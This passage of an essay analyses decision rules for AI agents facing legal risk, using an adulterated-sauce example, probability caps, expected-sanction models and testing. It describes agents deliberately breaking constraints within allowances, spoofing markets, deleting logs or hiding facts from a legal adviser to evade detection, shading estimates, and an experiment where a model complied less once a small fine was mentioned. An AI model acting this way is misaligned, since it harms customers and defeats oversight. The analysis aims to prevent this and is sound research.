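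An agent that reaches its limit can still continue the task. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the agent has a budget for tail risk, a measure of how bad the worst outcomes could be. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the agent returns to its previous state, rules out that action and tries another. This agent would reject the doubtful sauce and try the second kitchen.

Designers can also apply a cap during training. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune language models on new data while allowing performance to get appreciably worse on at most 5% of a set of safety examples. In their tests, half of the new data was deliberately harmful, and they report that their method consistently did better than the seven defences they compared it with.

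A limit on the overall rate of violations, though, still lets an agent commit some deliberately. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that deliberately break a constraint when their allowance permits it, because doing so lowers the score they are designed to minimise. In one test environment, a standard controller's score averaged 0.96 on the runs that broke the constraint and 16.38 on those that kept it. Suppose the sauce maker's developer allows at most 2% of shipments to be adulterated. After ninety-nine sound shipments, the agent could send out a batch it had identified as adulterated and still meet the target.

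The simplest remedy is to apply the cap to each shipment separately, on the evidence the agent has at the time. The known bad batch then stays in the warehouse, because its probability of being bad is near 100%. The remedy in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* is to optimise only the performance of runs that satisfy the constraint. For the sauce maker, this would mean giving the agent credit only for the profit on sound batches.

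### A prohibition is not a price

The moral case for a cap on the probability starts from the fact that sauce that may be adulterated is no safer to eat when a customer offers ten times the usual price for it. A law against selling adulterated food forbids the sale rather than permitting it to anyone willing to pay the fine, so a seller who would run a larger risk for a larger profit has misunderstood the law.

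Moral philosophers discuss the same idea in terms of constraints. A constraint is a reason against a type of act, such as killing or lying, that can hold even when one such act would prevent several others. Those who accept constraints, usually called deontologists, need a way to apply them to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that they can't forbid every risk of breaking a constraint, because it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport even though the driver might kill a pedestrian. If they forbade only acts that were certain to break a constraint, the constraint would almost never apply. A natural solution is to set a probability threshold, which could differ between constraints. For example, an act might be permissible only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%.

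A reader made much the same proposal for AI in 2022, in response to O'Keefe's online post sketching an early version of law-following AI. O'Keefe had suggested giving legal risks a heavy weight in the agent's objective. The reader objected that the agent would still be weighing those risks against benefits. A chess program never considers an illegal move, and the reader thought an AI system should likewise never consider an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The reader added that the system shouldn't have to use a huge amount of computation to estimate that chance.

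The philosopher Seth Lazar, by contrast, accepts deontological constraints but argues in *Duty and Doubt* that a reason should count in proportion to its probability, with no special threshold. On his view, the reason against shipping is eight times as strong at 40% as at 5%, other things being equal, and a strong enough reason for shipping could justify the higher risk. He also thinks that breaching some duties is a worse wrong if the breach was more probable when the person acted, because taking a bigger risk with someone shows them less respect. This supports considering the probability but doesn't require a cap on it.

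Weighing can nevertheless produce a cap if the benefits have an upper bound. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolute moral priorities by means of ordinary expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this can work. Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many lives are at stake, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no benefit can justify more than a 10% risk of killing, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. In general, if benefits can't exceed b and the violation counts as −D, the highest risk that any benefit can justify is

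t = b / D.

For the sauce maker, b = 100 and D = 5,000 would give a limit of 2%. The agent would still weigh risks below that limit, and an order worth 10 units would justify a risk of no more than 0.2%. So someone who wants the agent to weigh costs and benefits can still accept a fixed limit, as long as they agree that the value of profit has an upper bound.

### Arbitrary numbers and sharp edges

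Critics of thresholds ask why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the threshold. He imagines someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. If there was no promise, he values going to the game at 20 and painting at 5.

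At a 50% probability of a promise, painting has a 50% chance of the infinitely good outcome and the game has no chance of it. Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Painting is thus at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney argues that choosing the game would therefore be irrational. The argument fails at 49%, because the game then has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance. In a variant where the team might lose and spoil the afternoon, the threshold falls to 40%.

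This gives a principled limit, but it is far too high for contaminated food. Tarsney finds it hard to accept even for a judge who is 49% sure that the defendant is innocent, and he presents it as a minimum that leaves room for stricter principles. A developer who wants a limit of 2% or 0.1% needs a different argument for it.

A related complaint is that the agent would ship at 0.09% and refuse at 0.11%, although the two risks are nearly the same. The law also sets fixed limits, such as the half-per-cent limit on alcohol in sweets. These limits sometimes treat similar cases differently, but the mistake is small because the cases are so similar. The greater danger is that an agent that favours shipping will lower its estimate from 0.11% to 0.09% to justify doing so. A firm can guard against this by having a separate system estimate the probability without access to the profit figures.

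Lazar raises a subtler difficulty, which is that a risk above the threshold can be divided into possibilities that each fall below it. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. A dangerous change in the weather might be more likely than 1%, but the firefighter can divide it into many precise combinations of wind and temperature, each below 1%, and ignore them all. An agent could likewise divide the sauce's 5% risk into five possible contaminants at 1% each and claim that every one is within a 2% cap.

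This objection has a good reply for strict-liability offences. The prohibited fact is that the food is adulterated, so the agent has to count every way the batch could be adulterated towards the same limit.

### When refusing is costly or also illegal

The cap stays the same however much harm refusing would do. Suppose a relief kitchen has two hundred people to feed and only the sauce maker's goods to serve, and the probability of adulteration is 3%. An agent with a 2% cap refuses, just as it would if the buyer were a restaurant with plenty of other food.

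One response is to let the limit rise with how much would be lost by refusing. Tarsney shows that, if people are sufficiently uncertain about the value of their options in general, his argument yields limits that are higher when the safe option would mean a large loss and lower when the violation would be serious. But a limit that moved with every customer's offer would bring back the trade that the limit was meant to prevent. Tarsney acknowledges that sensitivity to both the probability and the seriousness of a violation pushes deontologists towards weighing expected values.

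A firm could set a higher limit in advance for a short list of emergencies in which refusal would endanger people, and require a human to confirm that one of them applies. It would never raise the limit for profit. The relief kitchen might then get its food at a 3% probability of the prohibited fact, but a restaurant would not, however much it offered to pay.

Sometimes every option exceeds the limit, because failing to act can also be an offence. For example, one strict-liability law might require a firm to report any adulterated batch by midnight, while another forbids reporting a sound batch as adulterated. Suppose the laboratory has closed, so the agent can't test the batch in time, and the form has no space to express doubt. If the probability of adulteration is 5%, reporting has a 95% chance of being an offence and not reporting has a 5% chance. An agent with a 2% cap would exceed it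 either way.

The developer therefore has to add a fallback, such as taking the action with the lowest probability of an offence, which here means staying silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausibly fanatical to minimise the probability of violating a constraint whatever the consequences, but this criticism is weaker if the agent does so only when every option exceeds the cap.

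Alternatively, the agent could rank the offences and avoid the worst one first. Roboticists call methods for handling conflicting rules minimum-violation planning, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) develops a version in which some rules take strict priority over others. If leaving contaminated food unreported is much worse than a false alarm, the agent would file the report despite the 95% chance that it is false. If there is time, it should ask a manager before doing either.

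### Setting the limit

The most obvious basis for a limit is how serious the offence is. Lazar suggests that people should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad, and the formula t = b / D gives the same result, since a larger D means a lower limit. An agent might refuse to act if the probability of killing someone is above one in a million, of selling contaminated food above 0.1%, or of making a harmless labelling mistake above 2%.

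The maximum penalty is a poor guide here to how serious a violation is. Sauce with cleaning fluid in it and a sweet with slightly too much alcohol both count as adulterated food and carry the same basic maximum of a year in prison. The limit should depend on the harm the agent has reason to suspect, even when the offence is the same.

A firm could also base the limit on careful human practice. If conscientious sauce makers find that one shipment in a thousand is adulterated despite their precautions, an agent that refused every shipment with a risk above 0.01% would probably have to stop shipping altogether. However, one in a thousand is an average. Most shipments might have carried almost no risk and a few might have carried 1%, so a firm could need a limit well above 0.1% per shipment to match careful practice. Human practice also reflects how much people have time to check. If an agent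 can read every maintenance log in seconds, a risk that was reasonable for a busy manager may not be reasonable for the agent.

A regulator could set the limit instead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A sauce maker that chooses its own limit keeps the profit while its customers bear much of the risk. A regulator can hear from both the maker and its customers, and a common limit would stop firms from competing by using less cautious agents.

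An official limit would need careful drafting, because section 331(a) makes no exception for improbable contamination. If the limit were 0.1% and an agent shipped a batch with an estimated 0.09% probability of adulteration, the firm would still have committed the offence if the batch turned out to be adulterated, unless the legislature had also created a defence.

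## Weighing the expected sanction against the benefit

An agent with a probability cap accepts the same maximum probability of an offence for a $20 sale as for a $400 one. Under an expected-sanction rule, that maximum depends on how much the act would earn and the sanction for an offence.

The idea comes from *Crime and punishment* (1968), in which the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare costs and benefits like everyone else. In his model, someone commits a crime if the benefit exceeds the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it. A government can therefore reduce crime by spending more on police and courts, which makes conviction more likely, or by changing the size or form of the punishment. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that, because enforcement also costs money, Becker concluded that there is an optimal amount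 of crime, at which society loses least from crime and law enforcement combined.

A car thief knows that he is stealing and is unsure only whether the police will catch him. The sauce maker's agent is also unsure whether shipping is an offence at all, so the model needs a second probability. Let b be the benefit of shipping, S the sanction, and d the probability that the authorities detect and punish an offence if there is one. The firm suffers the sanction only if the batch is adulterated and the authorities find out, so the agent ships if

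b > p × d × S,

which is the same as

p < b / (d × S).

In the sauce example b is $400 and S is the firm's whole loss of $20,000. The agent ships whenever p is below 2% if detection is certain, or below 20% if the authorities detect one offence in ten. At the original 5%, an agent that can't test the batch refuses if detection is certain, because the expected sanction is $1,000, but ships if the authorities detect one offence in ten, because the expected sanction is then only $100. At 40% it refuses in both cases, whereas an agent that refused only what it believed to be illegal would ship.

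### An AI agent that treats sanctions as costs

Critics of Becker's model say that real offenders have poor information and don't rationally weigh the expected sanction against the benefit. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that the model fits some AI agents better than it fits people. A developer can build an agent to maximise expected utility, and such an agent has no moral rights against being used purely as a means of deterrence. They call this agent a *machina economica*, or a *machina economicissima* if it considers only its user's interests.

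Nerantzi and Sartor's main example is a trading agent whose owner tells it to maximise profit. The agent works out that it can earn more by spoofing, which means placing large orders that it intends to cancel. Nobody at the firm intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, and the agent lacks the moral capacities that criminal responsibility requires. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore propose changing the agent's calculation before it acts, instead of looking for someone to blame.

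For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In their example, manipulating the market earns 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because the owner's reputation suffers. Honest trading earns 2. With a 20% probability of detection, the expected utility of manipulation is

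0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 lowers the outcome of detected manipulation from 8 to −92, and the total becomes

0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4.

The agent now trades honestly. In this example any sanction above 38 would have been enough.

The user's interests determine the agent's utility function, and the law determines the sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor want civil and criminal sanctions to work differently. Civil damages make the agent pay for the harm it causes, so it may still break a contract if it gains more than the other party loses. For crimes, they adopt the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that the sanction should exceed both the harm and the offender's gain, so that committing a crime is never worthwhile. They would still limit the sanction's size, because courts sometimes punish the innocent and an act that is normally criminal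 can be justified in an emergency. An agent without moral judgement can recognise such an emergency only roughly, by whether the benefit outweighs even a stiff sanction.

They accept that developers could build a *machina legalis*, which rules out whatever the law prohibits before it considers profit. They nonetheless want legislators to design sanctions for self-interested agents. A self-interested agent needs only a single calculation for profit and compliance, and the law has to deal with agents that have no other reason to comply. A hybrid could treat the gravest crimes, such as homicide, as absolute limits and lesser ones as very high costs.

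Their proposal covers only intentional crimes. In the economic theory they rely on, one purpose of requiring intent is to avoid deterring useful activities that occasionally cause harm. Applying the formula to strict-liability offences is an extension, and it requires another possible outcome. With detection one time in ten, the sauce maker's agent faces these:

| Outcome of shipping | Probability | Result for the firm |
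|---|---|---|
| The batch is sound | 95% | +$400 |
| The batch is adulterated and nobody finds out | 4.5% | +$400 |
| The batch is adulterated and the authorities find out | 0.5% | −$19,600 |

Shipping is worth $300 on average, and holding the batch back is worth nothing, so the agent ships.

Doubt about the facts also makes a given sanction less effective. If an offence has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the sanction has to exceed $4,000 to deter an agent that knows the batch is bad, and $80,000 to deter one that puts the probability at 5%. The sauce maker's $20,000 loss is therefore large enough to deter the first agent but not the second.

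In 2024 Nerantzi and Sartor left open whether people should be criminally liable for deploying an agent that sanctions can't deter. Their later chapter, *Crimes without criminals* (2025), sorts harms from AI into easy, medium and hard cases, and argues that only the hard ones leave nobody culpable. Nerantzi answers the earlier question in her doctoral thesis, whose abstract appears in *AI-Crime*, the European University Institute's announcement of her thesis defence in April 2026. According to the abstract, only humans are eligible for punishment, either for delegating carelessly or for failing to build a compliance mechanism into an agent, such as the "AI deterrence formula". *AI Crime*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes the project in which she is continuing this work, with a book expected in 2027 or 2028.

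### Judging consequences as if everyone knew the facts

An agent that uses the real probability of detection can profit by lowering it. Suppose the probability is 100% while the maintenance log exists but 10% if the agent deletes it. At p = 5%, deleting the log cuts the expected sanction from $1,000 to $100, and the shipment becomes worthwhile. Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent has the same incentive. It would manipulate the market despite the sanction of 100 if it could reduce the probability of detection from 20% to below about 7.8%.

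O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1* sketches a law-following agent that chooses between three responses. If an act is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't do it. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information to an adviser called the Counselor, asks what legal consequences to expect, and weighs them against the benefit to its principal. Otherwise it goes ahead. The Counselor could be a human lawyer or the agent itself, though O'Keefe expects an at least partly automated Counselor to work best in the long run.

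The Counselor estimates the consequences of an idealised legal dispute in which everyone knows all the relevant facts and both sides have equally good legal help. It does not predict what would really happen to the firm, because hidden evidence or a corrupted trial could change that.

Such a court would know whether the sauce was adulterated. The agent still doesn't know when it decides, so p remains in the calculation, but d becomes 1. The agent ships only if

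b > p × S,

and the limit is 2% even if real detection is rare. Deleting the log no longer helps, because the imagined court knows what it said. If deleting it costs anything, the agent is better off leaving it alone.

The agent could still gain by hiding facts from the Counselor. If it reported a 1% probability of adulteration instead of 5%, the Counselor would put the expected sanction at $200 and the agent would ship. O'Keefe recognises this danger and says that getting an AI system to reveal what it knows is an open problem. The sauce maker could reduce the danger by letting the Counselor read the maintenance logs directly.

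The stipulation also covers only legal consequences. Suppose $15,000 of the firm's loss is the fine and legal costs, and the other $5,000 is the recall and lost business, which happen only if someone actually finds out. If the real chance of detection is one in ten, an adulterated batch counts as a loss of $15,500 ($15,000 plus a tenth of $5,000), and the limit is 2.6%. The agent would still gain a little by hiding the contamination from customers.

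O'Keefe's middle branch can also allow very risky acts if the benefit is large enough. Suppose "clearly illegal" means a probability of at least 95%. At 94%, the expected sanction is $18,800, so a customer who offered $40,000 would get the batch. At 96%, no offer would be enough. Giving legal risks heavy weight, as O'Keefe would, solves only part of this problem. If the agent multiplied the sanction by ten, its limit would be 0.2% for the $400 order but still 20% for the $40,000 one.

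### Prices and sanctions

People are meant to weigh some legally required payments against the benefit of the conduct. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which someone pays for doing what the law permits, from a sanction, which the law imposes for doing what it forbids. The charge for a parking space is a price, while the fine for parking in front of a fire station is a sanction, even if the amounts are equal.

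According to Living Economics' summary, *Prices and Sanctions?*, a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone. Suppose a factory pays $5 for each kilogram of waste it discharges. It will discharge another kilogram whenever avoiding this would cost more than $5. If it instead faces a $10,000 fine for discharging more than 100 kilograms, it has a strong reason to stop at 100. Prices are especially efficient when some firms can comply much more cheaply than others. The exact size of a sanction may matter less than where the law draws the line, because most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable penalty. But some people treat the sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of being caught, as an agent with an expected-sanction rule does.

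Weighing the expected sanction against the benefit would do little damage if fines were based on the harm. Under the standard formula, as FindLaw gives it, the best fine under strict liability equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25% of the time, the fine should be $4,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, so someone who weighs costs and benefits will do the act only if the gain is greater than the harm.

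The penalties for adulterated food don't follow this formula. The basic maximum in Counsel Stack's *21 U.S.C. § 333 (Penalties)* is the same however much harm the food does. If the authorities detected one offence in ten, the maximum fine of $1,000 would be right for a shipment that did $100 of harm, and sauce containing cleaning fluid could easily do more than that to a single customer. Federal law's general provisions on fines may allow a court to impose more. Liability also begins abruptly at limits such as the one on alcohol in sweets, as Cooter's account of sanctions would predict. Other strict-liability laws might match fines to harm more closely, but an agent can't assume this. Even if a fine did match the harm, there would still be the moral objection that paying it doesn't give anyone permission to commit the offence.

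Telling an AI agent about the fine for breaking a law can make it weigh the fine against the benefit of breaking it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions included the requirement but no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a certified supplier every time. When they also included an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it recommended one only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the rate returned to 100%.

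On Becker's theory, adding a small fine should never reduce compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. However, five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Gemini did not consistently weigh costs either. When the instructions described certification as optional but a large fine as likely, it chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time. Each combination of model and instructions had at most 25 runs, so only the large differences are reliable. The models also had information showing which suppliers lacked the certificate, so the experiment tested their response to uncertain detection rather than to uncertain facts.

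### Low fines, weak enforcement and firms that cannot pay

If the sauce maker's agent counted only the $1,000 fine and detection were certain, its limit would be a 40% probability of adulteration. If the chance of detection were one in ten, it would have no limit, because the expected fine for shipping a batch it knew to be adulterated would be $100, less than the $400 profit.

Part of the answer is to count everything the firm would lose, including the recall, legal costs and lost business. A manager also has to consider the risk of prison. Nerantzi and Sartor propose that the legislature raise the sanction above the offender's gain. The sauce maker can't change the statute, but its developer can enter a figure larger than the statutory fine, such as one based on the harm to customers.

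O'Keefe's stipulation deals with weak enforcement by setting d to 1. If legislators had already raised the fine because offences are hard to detect, this can make an agent more cautious than they intended. In FindLaw's example, the agent would compare the whole $4,000 fine with its gain and turn down an act that earned $3,000 and did $1,000 of harm. That refusal loses society $2,000 if the fine is a price, but it is right if the fine is a sanction, because the law then forbids the act regardless of its net benefit.

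The less of the sanction a firm can pay, the less it has to lose and the more risk its agent will take. Suppose the sauce maker has only $5,000 and its owner thinks only about money. Because the firm can lose at most $5,000, the limit rises to 8% with certain detection and 80% with detection one time in ten. The developer can prevent this by using the full $20,000 in the calculation whatever the firm owns. O'Keefe suggests that his approach may work particularly well if the law also requires those who deploy AI systems to carry insurance.

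It is also doubtful whether penalties can deter software at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison would influence them. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes Lemley and Casey's claim that sanctions will deter robots only if the robots' algorithms take the sanctions into account. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that capable agents already respond to incentives, including liability and punishment, as long as the incentives help or hinder the agents' goals and the agents learn about them.

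These claims are compatible, because an agent that the sauce maker has told to maximise sales may ignore a fine that its owner has to pay, while one told to maximise profit after penalties will count it. The developer's choice of goal therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. Threatening the agent itself is harder. Kolt lists sanctions such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets, but says that designing them raises many difficulties. He adds that, at least in theory, an agent that regarded the law as binding would comply without any sanction.

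### A signed guaranty

A probability cap and an expected-sanction rule can lead to different decisions even when enforcement is perfect, because the law sometimes removes a penalty without removing the danger. For example, 21 U.S.C. § 333(c)(2) exempts good-faith sellers with a signed guaranty from the basic penalties "for having violated" section 331(a), which implies that a violation has still occurred. The exception does not cover the higher penalties for sellers who intend to defraud or mislead.

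A defence can depend on having a particular document. In *United States v. American Stores Company* (1960, Justia), a federal court in Maryland considered a shipment of apple sauce from Baltimore to Washington. There was evidence that mould had rotted the sauce. The sellers gave the investigator their supplier's name and address, but they lacked the written guaranty that this defence required, even though having one would not have affected the mould.

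Suppose two firms buy the same sauce in good faith from the same supplier. They then learn of a faulty valve at its factory, and each puts the probability of adulteration at 5%. One has a signed guaranty and the other doesn't. Without a guaranty, a firm loses $20,000 if the sauce proves adulterated. Suppose that the guaranty spares the other firm the $15,000 in fines and legal costs, leaving only the $5,000 for the recall and lost business. With certain detection, its limit is

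$400 / $5,000 = 8%.

Customers face the same 5% risk from either firm. Under the expected-sanction rule, the firm with the guaranty ships the goods, while the firm without one refuses. Both firms refuse if the risk is capped at 2%.

O'Keefe's stipulation makes no difference here. The imagined court knows what is in the jar, but it also knows about the guaranty and imposes no penalty. If the real chance of detection is only one in ten, the $5,000 counts as $500 and the limit rises to 80%.

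A guaranty may be evidence that the food is safe. GovInfo's text of the Code shows that section 331(h) prohibits giving a false one, so a supplier has a reason to check before signing. An agent with a cap should take this into account, but it would still refuse if the guaranty halved the probability from 5% to 2.5%. The prohibition also exempts suppliers who relied on a similar guaranty from someone else, so a firm may hold the last in a series of guaranties without any of the signatories having tested the food.

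A defender of the expected-sanction rule could reply that the law deliberately puts responsibility on suppliers, who are better placed to know what is in the jar. That is a good reason not to punish an innocent reseller, but a weaker one for the reseller's agent to ship after learning about the valve. The developer could have the agent weigh the harm to customers instead of the penalty to the firm. If an adulterated batch would do $20,000 of harm, the limit would be 2% with or without a guaranty. The developer would have to estimate that harm, though, because the statute doesn't specify it.

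## Checking the facts before acting or refusing

The sauce maker's agent can also test the jars to find out what is in them. An agent with a check-first rule compares the value of testing, shipping and refusing, and chooses the option worth most. Agents with the other three rules take the factual probability as given.

Let b be the profit from shipping, L the loss if the batch proves adulterated, and c the cost of a test that is never wrong. Shipping untested is worth b − pL on average, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that tests pays c whatever the result and earns b only if the batch is sound, so testing is worth (1 − p)b − c. Testing beats shipping when

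p > c / (L − b),

and it beats refusing when

p < 1 − c / b.

With a profit of $400, a loss of $20,000 and a $30 test, the agent should test whenever p, the probability of the prohibited facts, is between about 0.15% and 92.5%. Without a test, it would refuse whenever p is above about 2%.

| Factual probability | Ship untested | Test first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $380 | $370 | $0 | Ship |
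| 1% | $200 | $366 | $0 | Test |
| 5% | −$600 | $350 | $0 | Test |
| 40% | −$7,600 | $210 | $0 | Test |
| 95% | −$18,600 | −$10 | $0 | Refuse |

At a probability of 5%, testing earns the firm $350 more than refusing would. At 40%, testing still earns $210, while an agent with a belief rule would have shipped the batch untested at an average loss of $7,600. A cap alone gives an agent no reason to check when the probability is below the limit. At 1%, an agent with a 2% cap would ship the batch untested and earn $166 less than if it had tested.

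The size of the loss affects only the lower end of the range. A firm that tests never ships a bad batch, so its choice between testing and refusing is the same whether a bad batch would have cost $20,000 or $2 million.

The test is worth most when the probability of the prohibited facts is 2%, the point at which the agent would otherwise be indifferent between shipping and refusing. It is then worth $392 (98% of $400) before subtracting its cost. The agent should not buy a test that costs more than $392, whatever the probability.

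Testing also removes much of the difference a signed guaranty made. A good-faith reseller with a guaranty loses only $5,000 if the sauce is adulterated, so at a 5% chance of adulteration its agent would ship rather than refuse. But testing is worth $350 on average, compared with $150 for shipping untested. If detection is certain, both resellers' agents test the sauce. If the authorities detect only one offence in ten, the firm with the guaranty expects to lose only $500 on a bad batch, and its agent won't pay for a test unless p is above 30%.

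### Tests that make mistakes

Suppose the laboratory catches 95% of bad batches and clears 98% of good ones. Of 10,000 batches with a 5% probability of adulteration, 500 are bad and 25 of those pass. Of the 9,500 good ones, 9,310 pass. The probability that a batch is bad once it has passed is therefore

25 / (25 + 9,310) = 0.27%.

Odds make repeated tests easier to follow. The odds of adulteration start at 1 to 19, and each clear result multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.051. A second clear result lowers the probability to about 0.014%. This assumes the two tests are independent, meaning that a bad batch that passed once is no more likely than any other bad batch to pass again.

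| Evidence about the batch | Factual probability | Within 2%? | Within 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | No | No |
| One clear result | 0.27% | Yes | No |
| Two independent clear results | 0.014% | Yes | Yes |
| One failure, then one clear result | 11% | No | No |

A cap of one in a million would take four independent clear results in a row.

The agent has to count failed tests as well as clear ones. If it could discard failed tests and keep retesting until one came back clear, it would report a 0.27% probability that a batch was unsound when the true probability was 11% or more. The firm also loses some good sauce to failed tests, because at a starting probability of 5%, about two in seven of the batches that fail are sound.

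On the firm's figures, running a second test after one clear result is worth only about $12 more than shipping at once. A third test would cost $30 and save less than $3 on average. An agent with a 0.1% cap needs the second test regardless of the savings, because it can't ship without it.

Repeated tests are often not independent. If cleaning fluid settles at the bottom of the vat and the laboratory draws its sample from the top, a second sample from the top will probably miss it too. Suppose a bad batch that has passed once has an 80% chance of passing again. A second clear result then lowers the probability that the batch is bad only from 0.27% to 0.22%. An agent that treated the tests as independent would report 0.014%, about sixteen times too low, and wrongly conclude that the batch was within a 0.1% cap. It should order a different check, such as a sample from the bottom of the vat or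 an inspection of the valve. For the same reason, an AI agent learns little by asking itself twice what the maintenance log implies.

### When ignorance pays

It may seem obvious that free information can't hurt. I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good showed that in Leonard Savage's decision theory a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. The idea behind the proof is that an agent can always look at the evidence and then do what it would have done anyway. Write U(a | r) for the expected value of action a after a test result r. By the agent's own probabilities,

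average over r of [best U(a | r)] ≥ best [average over r of U(a | r)].

The left side is the value of choosing after the result, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. With a free, perfect test of the doubtful batch, the left side is $380 and the right side is zero. The two sides are equal if no possible result would change the decision. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a smudged laboratory report that leaves the reader only fairly sure of the result.

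The proof assumes that learning the result doesn't change what each action leads to. Under a knowledge requirement it does, because a bad result can turn a lawful shipment into a crime. Suppose the offence required knowledge and the firm's whole $20,000 loss came from a conviction. With a 5% chance that the batch was bad, an untested shipment would then be worth the full $400. If the agent took a free test, it would ship only if the batch passed, for an average of $380. An agent that cared only about the firm's money would pay up to $20 not to see the result.

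Hamdani, in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* (2007), uses this difference to explain why legislatures impose strict liability. The conventional explanation is that it saves prosecutors from proving a state of mind. Hamdani argues that it can also induce people who are genuinely ignorant to find out the facts, whereas the usual fault requirement lets them go ahead without penalty. The law has less to add where the market already makes ignorance expensive, so he expects strict liability to be most useful where ignorance costs the offender almost nothing. One of his examples is selling liquor to minors, since a shop loses no business by failing to ask a customer's age. The sauce maker has more reason to test even without a criminal law, because bad sauce leads to recalls and lost customers.

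Economists reached a similar conclusion about civil liability. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 articles, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* and a companion article by Kaplow and Shavell. Both found that strict liability leads people to acquire the socially best amount of information and then to take the right amount of care. Shavell found that the outcome under negligence depends on the details of the rule. An injurer who is strictly liable in tort pays for all the harm, so a test saves the injurer as much as it saves society. A criminal fine with a fixed maximum isn't tied to the harm in this way, so the result applies to the sauce maker only to the extent that its $20,000 loss matches the harm an adulterated batch would do to customers.

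Insurance can remove the incentive to check the facts. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider people who don't know whether their activity is dangerous or safe. Finding out lets them choose the right precautions, but they may learn that their activity is the dangerous kind, which costs more to insure. Someone who stays ignorant can insure against both possibilities at an average price. When insurance is available, information can therefore have negative value to the person who would acquire it, even if it is free and liability is strict. This is a reason to be cautious about O'Keefe's suggestion that compulsory insurance would help law-following AI, because an agent that counted only the firm's uninsured losses might stop ordering tests. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that their analysis extends to regulatory fines but not to penalties that nobody can insure against, such as prison.

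### Strict liability does not make everyone check

Hamdani also claims that strict liability produces the efficient amount of inquiry. Parameswaran (2021) disputes this in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, a preliminary draft. In his model, an actor commits a crime only if the prohibited fact is true and the probability the actor assigned to it was at or above a threshold. A threshold of zero gives strict liability, and raising it towards one gives a knowledge requirement. Actors in the model also disagree about how likely the authorities are to detect an offence.

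Strict liability then gives the right incentive only to people with one particular belief about how likely detection is. Those who think detection is more likely than that check some cases that aren't worth checking, and abandon others that a test might have shown to be lawful. Those who think it very unlikely never check, because they would go ahead even if they knew they were committing an offence. For the sauce maker, this happens when the chance of detection is below 2%. The expected loss on a batch the agent knows to be bad is then less than $400, so it would ship the batch whatever the test result. O'Keefe's stipulation that the agent assume an offence will be detected restores the agent's reason to test.

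In Parameswaran's analysis, a fault requirement discourages some inquiries and encourages others. An actor who puts the probability of the prohibited facts below the threshold for fault gains nothing by inquiring, but one who puts it just above has a strong incentive to inquire, because a reassuring result will bring it below the threshold. Some will order a test only for this protection and go ahead whatever it shows. If courts can't penalise people for staying ignorant, he finds that the best threshold lies between strict liability and recklessness, and that it approaches strict liability as easily obtained information becomes perfectly accurate. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where accurate checks are easy, as they often are for software that can search a firm's records in seconds.

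His model also gives a formula for when to check. Suppose a test costs almost nothing and is right with probability γ, whether the batch is good or bad. It can change the decision only if the odds of the prohibited fact are within a factor of γ / (1 − γ) of the odds at which the actor is indifferent between acting and refusing. For the sauce maker, the indifference odds are 1 to 49 (a 2% probability). A test that is right 95% of the time gives a factor of 19, so it is useful when p is between about 0.11% and 28%.

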